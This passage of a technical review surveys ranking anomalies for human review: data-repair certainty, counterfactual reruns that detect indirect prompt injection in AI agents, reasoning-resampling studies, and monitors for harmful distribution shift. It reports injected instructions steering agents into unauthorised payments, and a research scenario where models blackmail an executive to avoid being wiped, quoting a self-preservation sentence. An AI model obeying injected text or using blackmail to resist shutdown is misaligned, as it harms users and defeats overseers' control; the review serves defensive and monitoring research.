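A gap in the training data can affect every prediction a model makes, so testing its effect means retraining the model for each possible repair. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, start from a list of candidate repairs for each incomplete record. Choosing one candidate per record gives one possible version of the dataset. They call a prediction certain if the models trained on all these versions agree on it. Cleaning the data can't change a certain prediction, as long as the true values are among the candidates.

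Fifty incomplete records with five candidates each have about 10³⁵ possible versions, too many to try. Karlaš and colleagues found a shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the majority label of the most similar training records. Suppose the lender has only two past borrowers and predicts each applicant's outcome from the borrower with the closer income. One earned 28,000 and repaid. The other defaulted, and his income is missing, with candidates of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000. An applicant earning 30,000 is closer to the borrower who repaid whichever candidate is true, so her prediction is certain. For an applicant earning 38,000, only the 40,000 candidate would make the defaulter the closer match. Her flip probability is one third if the candidates are equally likely and the lender would otherwise have predicted repayment.

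When there are two possible labels, the program only needs to check the least favourable version. It moves every defaulter as close to the applicant as the candidates allow and every repayer as far away as they allow. If the prediction is still repayment, it is certain.

The same calculation can be used to decide which records to clean first, a method Karlaš and colleagues call CPClean. For each incomplete record, the program treats each candidate in turn as the true value and calculates the entropy that would remain in the predictions on a set of validation cases. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when all versions agree. In one of their examples, cleaning the first record would leave an entropy of either 0 or 0.17, which averages about 0.09, while cleaning the second would leave 0.17, so a person cleans the first. The program then recalculates, and cleaning stops when every validation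 prediction is certain.

They tested this on four datasets. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between a model trained on the true values and one trained with every missing value replaced by the column's average or most common entry. For the baby products, accuracy was 66.8% with the true values and 58.9% with the replacements.

| Dataset | Incomplete records cleaned before all predictions were certain | Gap closed by then | Gap closed after cleaning 20% |
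|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products | 64% | 99% | 72% |
| Supreme | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank | 93% | 102% | 52% |
| Puma | 63% | 102% | 40% |

HoloClean, a program that repairs data without regard to their later use, closed at most 11% of the gap and made two of the four models worse. The experiment favoured CPClean in one respect, because Karlaš and colleagues deleted values themselves in every dataset except the baby products, more often from the features that mattered most to accuracy. Only the baby products data had values that were already missing. They also simulated the person doing the cleaning, who always picked the best candidate.

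Certainty is hard to reach because a single odd combination of candidates is enough to rule it out. That may be why the bank data needed so much cleaning. A team with little time would do better to follow the order and stop early, as the last column suggests. It would also want to replace entropy with loss, since entropy ignores how serious each wrong prediction is.

Later work extends the idea to other models. *Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning* (2024) looks for a model that is best whatever the missing values are. Such a model existed for two real datasets, one about American football and one about COVID, so nobody had to fill in the missing values, which were in features with no bearing on the outcome. For cases where no such model exists, Zhen, Prayoga and colleagues look for the smallest set of missing values that someone has to fill in (*Learning Over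 Dirty Data with Minimal Repairs*, 2025). They prove that finding this set is NP-hard for some popular models, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and they offer faster approximations.

### Repairs that add errors

The priority score assumes that a review never turns a correct value into a wrong one, but automatic repair often does. *Automatic Data Repair* (Ni, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 repair algorithms by their error drop rate, the net reduction in errors as a share of the original number. On hospital records with 509 wrong entries, one algorithm corrected 417 of them but made 462 correct entries wrong, leaving 45 more errors overall. Of the 53 runs the algorithms completed across five datasets, 36 increased the number of errors. Only Baran reduced errors on all five datasets, and it had help from a separate error detector and at least 20 records cleaned by hand.

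Fewer errors did not reliably mean better results either. Some models trained on perfectly clean data did worse than the same models trained on dirty data. Ni and colleagues ranked the algorithms by errors removed and again by the performance of models trained on the repaired data. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.53 for classification and below 0.2 for the other three tasks. Repair with a well-chosen algorithm still improved performance in the great majority of cases. Most algorithms also did better when they left alone any value that a good error detector judged to be correct.

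*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports a more favourable result for data on materials that a program had extracted from scientific papers. When 15% of the values were wrong, a model's prediction error rose by 32%, and cleaning in several layers removed nearly all of that increase. But one layer, which flags values that are surprising given a model's predictions, flagged 4.5% of the records when there were no errors, and deleting those records made predictions slightly worse. Only about half of its flags were right. The paper therefore recommends using the flags to choose which values to check, never as grounds for deletion.

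Language models can also propose repairs, so they could supply the replacements for a counterfactual test. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tested eight models by moving known errors to records with substitute names, and found that some repairs depended on information about the named items from the model's training data. A model that can restore a famous film's release date this way may do much worse on an unknown patient's creatinine level.

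### Rerunning an agent without its user's request

AI agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers can write. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text, hoping the agent will follow them. Here the suspect item is a passage of text, and the decision is the agent's next action, such as making a payment.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by removing the user's request instead of the suspect text. It runs the agent a second time with the same web pages and emails, but replaces the request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If the agent still tries to make the same payment, the user's request can't have been the reason for it, so MELON stops the agent. The warning sign is therefore an unchanged action, unlike in the example of the patient's creatinine. The second run may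 reach the payment sooner because it has no other work to do, so MELON lists everything that run has tried and compares each new action in the original run with the whole list.

Other systems weaken the suspect text and leave the request in place. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite outside text so that it keeps its facts but no longer works as an instruction. The agent then repeats the step with the same history, using the rewritten text, and AttriGuard blocks any original action that doesn't recur in substance. Both papers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The table gives averages over four kinds of attack, with the figure for an undefended agent first. The *AttriGuard* paper also retested MELON.

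| Defence and model | Source | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | Zhu and colleagues | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80% → 68% | About twice the model fees |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Flash | He and colleagues | 16.9% → 0.3% | 58% → 54% | 11 → 17 seconds |
| MELON, Llama 3.3 70B | He and colleagues | 15.5% → 10.5% | 60% → 54% | 14 → 29 seconds |
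| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | He and colleagues | 16.9% → 0% | 58% → 67% | 11 → 32 seconds |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | He and colleagues | 15.5% → 0% | 60% → 54% | 14 → 41 seconds |

Zhu and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 1.3% against MELON on the same Llama model, so the 10.5% result may partly reflect differences in the attacks and set-up. He and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own system. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could keep adjusting their text succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may react differently.

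MELON flagged nine of the harmless tasks on GPT-4o (9.3%). At that rate, nearly all alerts would be false if attacks were rare. In all nine tasks, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues count these as real risks rather than errors, because anyone who can edit the source controls the agent. MELON also misses attacks that work through the agent's reply alone, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. These made up 73% of 66 attacks that got past it.

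Rerunning every step wastes effort when most steps can do no harm. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, test only privileged actions, such as sending a message or writing a file. For each part *X* of what the agent has read, they calculate

support from *X* = log P(action | everything) − log P(action | everything except *X*).

Suppose the agent would forward a file with probability 0.9. Without the user's request the probability is 0.6, and without a certain email it is 0.01. The request then contributes log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.4, and the email contributes log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. Because the email outweighs the request, CausalArmor has another model clean the email before the agent tries again. A small model calculates the contributions of all parts of the input at once, so the cleaning, which takes more computation, runs only when something outweighs the request.

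### An action can depend on a text for good reasons

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The payment depends heavily on the result of that search, as it should. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases. The agent took the same authorised action in both cases of a pair, but the user supplied a necessary detail, such as the account number, in one case and a legitimate tool supplied it in the other. They then calculated a score like CausalArmor's, which they had to reconstruct from its published description.

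The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 pairs. On average it moved further than when the action changed to one the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorised actions still scored as more attack-like overall, so the score contains information about attacks. But a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any authorised action caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 38% with another.

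They also tested AttriGuard, which blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones. With only 24 underlying cases, that difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that AttriGuard can tell the two apart. AttriGuard did better when they let the agent finish the task. Over 14 tasks with conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24% of runs without AttriGuard and 3% with it. The agent usually went on to do what the user wanted after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, but never did after it blocked an authorised one.

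These tests measure how much an action depends on a text. To triage anomalies, a team also needs the probability that the dependence is improper. In the payment example, the best evidence for that is whether the recipient is the person the user named, which the team can check without a rerun.

### Making the second run comparable

A language model can act differently on identical inputs. Suppose an agent sends a certain email in 70% of runs, with or without the suspect text. Two runs will then differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a single rerun without the text would often wrongly suggest that the text mattered. The tester therefore needs several runs with the text and several without it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this approach to find the step that caused a failure. It resamples one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

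*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule. It proposes several corrections to a step, reruns the later steps with each one, and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. Under this rule, the patient's creatinine gets the same score whether two replacements change the dose or all ten do. An accidental success also becomes more likely as the number of corrections grows. If each correction has a 5% chance of succeeding by accident, ten of them have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success.

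The second run also has to start from the same situation as the first. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. Yet five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so a tester who compared only the copies would have missed the divergences. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring that too removed every divergence. None of the divergences changed the final result in this experiment, which used a fixed program in place of the language model.

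A rerun must not repeat real actions such as payments, because the test would then cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Each time a tool returns a result, *AgentSentry* (2026) restores a saved state and reruns the agent from there without letting its actions take effect.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors search this text for alarming sentences. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such sentences cause the model's actions. In its scenario, an AI system reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the system that afternoon. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

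Macar and colleagues took four models and collected 20 pieces of reasoning from each that ended in blackmail. They cut the text off just before each sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then selected the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their endings with those reached when the original sentence was present. The possible endings ranged from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

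Removing a sentence once is not enough, because the model may write the same thing later. So the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to the endings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of endings with and without them was 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means the distributions are identical. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had larger effects.

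Unrealistic replacements give misleading results here too. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, the blackmail rate hardly changed. When they instead resampled until the model produced a sentence with the same meaning, the rate fell much further, in some cases to zero. The model often ignored or overrode sentences that didn't fit its reasoning, so a tester who used only handwritten ones would have wrongly concluded that expressing doubt has no effect on the decision to blackmail.

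Even a real effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from the sentence's content. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. It replaces the model's internal representation of one step with that of a step that implies a different, known answer. It counts the original step as used only if the model then gives that answer, because any other change could result from the disturbance.

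Testing sentences one at a time can also miss a cause spread across many of them. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose cases where it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the reasoning, a few sentences at a time, to a copy of the question with no hint. The wrong answer became steadily more common as they moved more sentences, usually without a jump at any one sentence. A ranking of single sentences would have put them all near the bottom, although together they changed the answer.

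One pass over a 200-sentence piece of reasoning needs 20,000 continuations, so Macar and colleagues recommend the method for later analysis and not for live monitoring. A monitoring team could still use it to learn which kinds of sentence matter, and rank live alerts accordingly. The team should be cautious, because the finding about self-preservation comes from one scenario, and Macar and colleagues stress that the finding doesn't settle whether something like self-preservation is at work inside the models. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated when nine models had internally settled on an answer, and found that the written text matched this on only 62% of steps.

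### Items that may matter later

An item that doesn't affect this decision can still reveal a fault or an intention that will affect another one. MELON, for example, is designed to ignore injections that fail. If the agent reads a hidden request for a payment but continues with the user's task, MELON raises no alert, because stopping the agent would only interrupt useful work. That is sensible for the current task, but the request still shows that somebody is attacking the agent, and the next attempt may be better written. Likewise, a model that only writes about its survival in one situation may act to protect it in another where it has more to gain.

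This is a good objection to discarding such items, but a weaker one to ranking them low. An item that changes nothing today doesn't need to interrupt a reviewer, as long as the system logs it and groups it with similar items, and someone reviews the groups. Suppose an agent meets 40 failed injections a day, all from one supplier's website, and that on average 1 attack in 400 would get through and cost £2,000. Like the lender's blank postcodes, these injections matter as a group, because the expected loss is £200 a day and someone can block the website in ten minutes. Grouping is also much less work than testing, since it needs no reruns.

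The log has to record what each test assumed, because a missing value that can't change any prediction for today's customers may change some when the lender enters a new market or replaces its model. A team should repeat the tests on logged items after such changes. It should also test alarming kinds of sentence in several scenarios before ranking them low everywhere.

Grouping fails when there may be only one clear sign before the harm occurs. If a model writes that it intends to disable its monitor, it would be foolish to wait for 39 similar statements, even if a rerun suggests that this one had no effect. Reviewers should examine such statements using the minimum share of review time reserved for possible disasters. Deciding which statements qualify requires judging their severity, which a counterfactual test doesn't measure. An attacker who knows that the system merely logs items that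 look harmless could also plant several that cause damage only in combination, so testers should sometimes remove everything from one source at once.

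## Telling harmful input shifts from harmless ones

A counterfactual test on one input can't detect a problem that appears only across many inputs. If a lender's applicants gradually get older, the model may make more mistakes even if every application is accurate and ordinary. Researchers call a lasting change in the stream of inputs a distribution shift. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error rate beyond a set tolerance, and benign otherwise.

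Suppose the model errs on 5% of applicants under 60 and 20% of those over 60, and 30% of applicants are over 60. The overall error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. If the older share rises to 50%, the error rate rises to 12.5%, even though the model works as well as before for people of any given age. If an equally large share of applications moves from one region to another, and the model errs equally often in both, the error rate stays the same. And if the older share falls from 30% to 10%, the error rate drops to 6.5%. In general,

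change in error rate = Σ (new share of group − old share of group) × error rate in group.

A test for changed inputs measures only the part in brackets. It compares a batch of new inputs with a reference batch and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain, so it would raise an alarm in all three cases. Larger batches make this problem worse. With 100,000 applications in each batch, a rise in the older share from 30% to 30.5% is 2.4 standard errors, which is enough for an alarm, but it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

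### From changed inputs to measured losses

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting shifts and also asked which shifts were malignant, meaning they reduced the model's accuracy. They proposed finding the new inputs that differ most from the old ones, obtaining labels (the right answers) for those, and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This needs few labels, but accuracy on the most unusual inputs may be much worse than accuracy on the stream as a whole.

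*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitor that tracks the model's losses rather than its inputs. Before deployment, the monitor uses labelled data to calculate an upper bound on the model's normal error rate. As true outcomes arrive, it calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance.

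Because the monitor checks repeatedly, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, however long the monitoring continues. Ordinary confidence intervals would not work here, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each check. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. The confidence sequence keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. A false alarm here means an alarm when the average error rate has stayed within tolerance, so the limit covers every kind of benign shift.

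This protection makes the alarm less sensitive. With 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, a simple 95% bound adds 3.9 percentage points to the 9.5% in the example, giving 13.4%, so a rise to 12.5% would almost never trigger an alarm. With 10,000 cases, the bound adds only 1.2 points.

The average also responds slowly if the model has worked well for a long time. Suppose the error rate is 9.5% for 300 days and then jumps to 12.5%, and the tolerance is 1 point. Even if the lender knew the exact error rate every day, the average since deployment would take another 150 days to pass 10.5%. If the jump had come after 30 days, it would have taken 15 days. Restarting the average every month would solve this, but each restart has its own chance of a false alarm.

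The biggest obstacle is that true outcomes may arrive late or never. A lender finds out only months later whether a borrower repays.

### Predicting which cases the model gets wrong

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing outcomes with estimates. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input alone. Such predictions are usually poor, so the method uses them only to separate high-error cases from the rest. On labelled data from before deployment, a program chooses the cut-offs that catch as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of wrong flags below a limit, such as 20%. After deployment, the monitor counts how many inputs the second model flags, subtracts the share of wrong flags it expects, and applies the same kind of bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use.

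The limit on false alarms now assumes that low-error inputs wrongly flagged by the second model do not make up a larger share of all inputs than they did before deployment. Suppose the second model flags 10% of inputs and a fifth of those flags are wrong, so wrong flags are 2% of all inputs. If the flagged share doubles to 20% and a fifth of the flags are still wrong, wrong flags rise to 4% of inputs. This breaks the assumption but does little harm, because the monitor estimates that 18% of inputs have high errors when the true figure is 16%. But if all the new flags are wrong, as can happen when new inputs look difficult but are easy, the true figure is still 8% and the monitor raises a false alarm.

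Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption roughly held in tests on four datasets. They withheld some kinds of case from training and then gradually brought them back. Fewer than 25% of the flags were wrong in almost every test, though the figure sometimes reached 40%. When given the true errors, the same test classed 41% of 7,273 simulated shifts as harmful. Without those errors, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

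Real shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues used 2014 census data to train a separate model for each US state and Puerto Rico to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They applied each model to the other places and to later years. Only 2% of the method's alarms were false, but it missed 52% of the harmful shifts. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been slight. The method's alarms came an average of about 430 cases after the shift began.

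### Disagreement between equally good models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar inputs but may differ on unfamiliar ones, and their disagreement is a reason to doubt the deployed model's answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) base a monitor called D3M on this idea in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

D3M needs a model whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single score. Before deployment, D3M takes a batch of familiar inputs and draws many alternative sets of answers from those ranges. It compares each set with the model's actual answers and records the largest share of the batch on which any set disagrees. It repeats this for many batches. After deployment, it does the same with each batch of new inputs. If the chosen false alarm rate is 5%, it raises an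 alarm when the disagreement is higher than in 95% of the familiar batches.

The theory concerns an idealised version that searches every model with a low error rate on the old data. If the right answer for each input has not changed and the search includes a perfectly accurate model, a harmful shift always increases the deployed model's disagreement with that model. But greater disagreement with one of the models searched doesn't always mean that a shift is harmful, because models can disagree about inputs that the deployed model gets right.

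Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which more disagreement proves more error, but no shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the size of the shift, measured as the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so their disagreement can't rise by more than the size of the shift. For example, if 20% of the probability moves, disagreement can rise by at most 20 percentage points, but the condition requires at least 40. So the theory does not rule out alarms about shifts that leave accuracy unchanged.

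D3M can also miss harmful shifts. It compares the highest disagreement on old inputs with the highest on new ones, and the two may come from different alternative models. If the old maximum is at least as high as the new one, the detection rate is at most roughly the false alarm rate, however much data the monitor collects. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is less likely when the deployed model is accurate to begin with.

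They tested D3M on three sets of data with known harmful shifts, allowing a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Data | Shifts detected from 10 inputs | Shifts detected from 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of photographs | 40% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied greatly between training runs. An older method, Detectron, did better on the first two datasets with 50 inputs (82% and 83%), but it needs the original training data and trains new models for each check.

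Hospital data provided a test of both kinds of shift. A model was trained on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly changed over the following years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than competing methods. Another version was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52. Its accuracy fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and every method detected that shift. D3M's advantage in this test was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms, though the test covered only one harmless shift in one dataset.

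### A few labels to correct many guesses

A team that can obtain a few true labels has a safer option. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small labelled sample with a much larger unlabelled one. Another model, or even the deployed model itself, guesses the labels. In the simplest version,

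estimated error rate = error rate by guessed labels on the large sample + (true error rate − error rate by guessed labels) on the small sample.

Suppose the deployed model's error rate on 10,000 cases is 8% when measured against guessed labels. On 200 cases with true labels, its error rate is 12% against the true labels and 9% against the guessed ones. The corrected estimate is 8% + 12% − 9% = 11%. The correction removes the bias of the guesses on average, however bad they are, and good guesses make the estimate more precise. If, on 5% of cases, the guessed and true labels disagree about whether the model erred, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 from the 200 true labels alone. Reaching 1.6 without the guesses would take about 420 true labels. When the guesses are poor, the method can give them less weight.

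The monitor then applies the same kind of bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas. Its limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift, regardless of how accurate the guesses are, because the true labels show when the guesses are wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor tracked performance more accurately and raised alarms sooner than existing methods in tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications.

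The true labels must come from a random sample of current cases, which can be hard to get. A lender, for example, learns only whether the people it approved repay, and those people are not typical of all applicants. Where a person can establish the right answer at once, as in reading X-rays, random audits of low-ranked cases can also supply these labels, as long as the team samples high-ranked cases too and weights the two groups correctly.

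### CALD and the region where a model errs

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a more recent disagreement test whose developers include Rabanser and two of the people who built D3M. CALD works with prior-fitted networks, which are trained on millions of artificial tables. Such a network takes a user's labelled table and the new cases as input and makes predictions without further training.

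CALD starts with a labelled set of familiar cases, called the anchor, and an unlabelled batch of new cases from the live system. For 50 short training steps, it adjusts the last part of the network to give the right answers on the anchor but reverse the network's earlier answers on the batch. If the batch resembles the anchor, these aims conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can reverse its answers there without getting worse on the anchor, and the anchor loss falls. CALD runs this procedure on many familiar batches beforehand, and raises an alarm if the anchor loss for a new batch is lower than for 95% of them.

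The tests covered 14 shifts. Seven were benign, meaning accuracy fell by less than 4.8 percentage points, and seven were harmful. Nguyen and colleagues ran CALD on two networks, TabPFN and TabICL, and compared it with 15 other methods. The figures below are their results averaged over each kind of shift.

| Method | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest familiar cases | 14% | 86% |
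| Comparison of whole batches (MMD) | 17% | 94% |
| The model's confidence in its answers | 45% | 95% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| CALD on TabICL | 57% | 95% |

The methods that compare only inputs detect harmful shifts mainly by raising an alarm at almost everything. CALD does much better, but its lead over a test of the model's confidence, which takes almost no extra computation, comes from a single dataset. There, a model that predicts income was applied to a population of women, and its accuracy rose by 9.4 points because fewer of them had high incomes. The confidence test raised an alarm every time on this harmless shift, while CALD never did. Without that dataset, both methods avoided false alarms on about half of the harmless shifts. CALD also had an advantage in the main comparison because its training speed was chosen using data from known shifts.

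The line between benign and harmful is also fairly arbitrary. The 4.8-point threshold reflects sampling error in the accuracy estimates, not how much harm a user would accept. The lender's rise from 9.5% to 12.5% would be benign by that standard. So would the 4.4-point fall in accuracy on a bank marketing dataset, where CALD almost always raised an alarm, though many banks would want that alarm.

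Nguyen and colleagues explain the remaining false alarms with a lemma, which is the general form of the sum in the lender example:

fall in accuracy = average over old cases of (*r* − 1) × *ℓ*.

Here *r* is a case's frequency after the shift divided by its frequency before, and *ℓ* is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Cases that the model gets right contribute nothing, however much their frequency changes. Accuracy falls only if the shift moves inputs into the region where the model errs. CALD's anchor loss responds to changes anywhere, and an accurate model gets most cases right, so many of the changes it detects have no effect on accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor that uses only the model's representation of the inputs can match harm perfectly.

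A team can still use old labels to learn roughly where the model errs. The lender who knows the 5% and 20% error rates can calculate the overall 12.5% rate from the new age mix, without new labels. The error estimator of Amoukou and colleagues does something similar for groups that nobody has defined in advance. Both calculations will be inaccurate if the model's error rate within a group changes.

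In a concept shift, the right answers change for the same inputs. In a recession, for example, loan applicants who look exactly like last year's may repay less often. If the inputs stay the same, no monitor can detect the change without new labels. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping the right answers in ten datasets, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. In nine of them, CALD distinguished the swapped data from unchanged data no better than it distinguished two unchanged batches from each other. In the tenth, the swapping procedure had also slightly altered the inputs.

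To reduce false alarms on benign shifts, Nguyen and colleagues added a confidence gate to CALD. With the gate, CALD raises an alarm only if its usual test detects a shift and the model's average confidence has fallen by more than a set amount. The share of benign shifts that triggered no alarm rose from 0.50 to 0.83, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell from 0.80 to 0.77. If 1 shift in 10 is harmful, the gate cuts false alarms from about 5.6 to 2 per true alarm.

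This is a good trade-off for a reviewer with limited time. But the gate works only if the model is less confident where it is less accurate, and a team can't check this on new inputs without labels. If the model is confidently wrong, the gate would suppress a true alarm. A concept shift that doesn't change the inputs wouldn't change the model's confidence either.

### What the limits on false alarms cover

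All five methods have a mathematical limit on false alarms, but the limits cover different things.

| Method | New labels needed | What the limit restricts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Every case | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Any shift that keeps average loss within tolerance |
| Zhang and colleagues | A sample in every round | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Any shift that keeps average loss within tolerance |
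| Amoukou and colleagues | None | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Any shift that keeps high-error cases within tolerance, if wrong flags do not become more common |
| D3M | None | Chance of a false alarm in each batch | Shifts that do not increase disagreement, for the idealised version |
| CALD | None | Chance of a false alarm in each batch | No shift at all |

A 5% false-alarm limit for each batch is much weaker than a 5% limit for all time. With the per-batch limit, a team that checks one batch a day would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the inputs never changed. CALD's stated limit with 50 familiar batches for comparison is about 7%, or 26 false alarms a year. But the batch tests react faster to new data because they don't average over the model's whole life.

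CALD's limit also doesn't cover alarms about benign shifts, and only experiments show that CALD raises no alarm for these shifts. Its detection guarantee covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets that Nguyen and colleagues checked met the guarantee's condition.

The methods with the strongest guarantees therefore use new labels. A team that can label even a small random sample should probably do so before adopting a more sophisticated test that doesn't use them.

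### When an early sign of change is worth an alert

Research on medical imaging gives a reason to raise alarms about shifts even when performance seems fine. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays, using artificial changes and the arrival of COVID-19. They found that monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect drift. Detection also depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

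This finding is consistent with the case for ignoring benign shifts, since a performance monitor is meant to raise no alarm when performance is stable, even if the inputs drift. But the COVID-19 example shows why stable performance may not be enough. A model that detects older conditions could stay just as accurate on those while many patients arrive with a new disease and the hospital needs the model to do a different job. A drift alarm could prompt someone to check whether the model still measures the right thing.

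Average performance can also hide harm to a group. Suppose the error rate for the lender's applicants over 60 rises from 20% to 25%, while their share of applications falls from 30% to 20%. The overall error rate falls from 9.5% to 9%, so a monitor that tracks only the average would show an improvement. Tracking each group separately would reveal the problem, but only for groups that somebody has defined.

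The strongest reason for an early alarm is that labels take time. Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a day, so the rise from 9.5% to 12.5% causes 300 extra wrong decisions a day. At £50 each, these cost £15,000 a day. Suppose too that 1 shift alarm in 20 reveals a change this harmful, and that an investigation costs £2,000 and always leads to an immediate repair.

| Time until true outcomes would reveal the problem | Expected saving from investigating an alarm |
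|---|---|
| 1 day | £750 |
| 10 days | £7,500 |
| 100 days | £75,000 |

A shift alarm that is false 19 times out of 20 is worth investigating if outcomes take months to arrive, but not if they arrive the next day. Each shift alarm should therefore enter the reviewers' queue as a single item, with a priority score that includes the loss from all the decisions the shift would affect before anyone noticed it by other means.

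A quick check can help the team decide whether an alarm needs a full investigation. If people can determine the right answers quickly, they can label a random sample of the new cases. For the lender, about 640 labels would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 9.5% to 12.5%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If outcomes take months, the team can look at which inputs changed and how often the model used to err on them. A growing share of applicants over 60 would deserve attention, while a shift between two regions with equal error rates could be logged. The team would need to revisit that shift, like other logged items, if the model or the market changed, for example if the growing region went into recession.

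### Equal error rates can hide unequal losses

Even a perfect test for harmful shift would not measure decision impact, because an error rate counts all mistakes equally. Suppose, as in the earlier phone call example, that wrongly refusing an applicant costs the lender £600 and making a bad loan costs £3,000. The model could make 950 mistakes a day both before and after a shift, yet cost the lender more afterwards because more of those mistakes are bad loans.

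| | Wrong refusals | Bad loans | Error rate | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 800 | 150 | 9.5% | £930,000 |
| After the shift | 400 | 550 | 9.5% | £1,890,000 |

The loss doubles, but a monitor that tracks accuracy would classify the shift as harmless. A shift can also lower accuracy without increasing the loss, if it adds many minor mistakes and removes a few serious ones.

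The sequential methods that use true labels can correct this, because their bounds work for any loss with a known maximum. If the lender counts a bad loan as 1 and a wrong refusal as 0.2, the average loss per application rises from 0.031 to 0.063. If the lender knew only how much worse one mistake is than the other, it could track net benefit instead. D3M and CALD can't be weighted this way, since they count disagreement about a £600 mistake as much as disagreement about a £3,000 one. They can indicate that a model may have become less reliable, but the team has to work out separately what the extra mistakes would cost.

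## Controlled studies of people responding to alerts

Even a perfect ranking does no good if the reviewer approves everything. Experiments with people can measure how a reviewer's attention declines, which simulations such as Turan's assume. Psychologists were running such experiments long before anyone had to supervise an AI agent.

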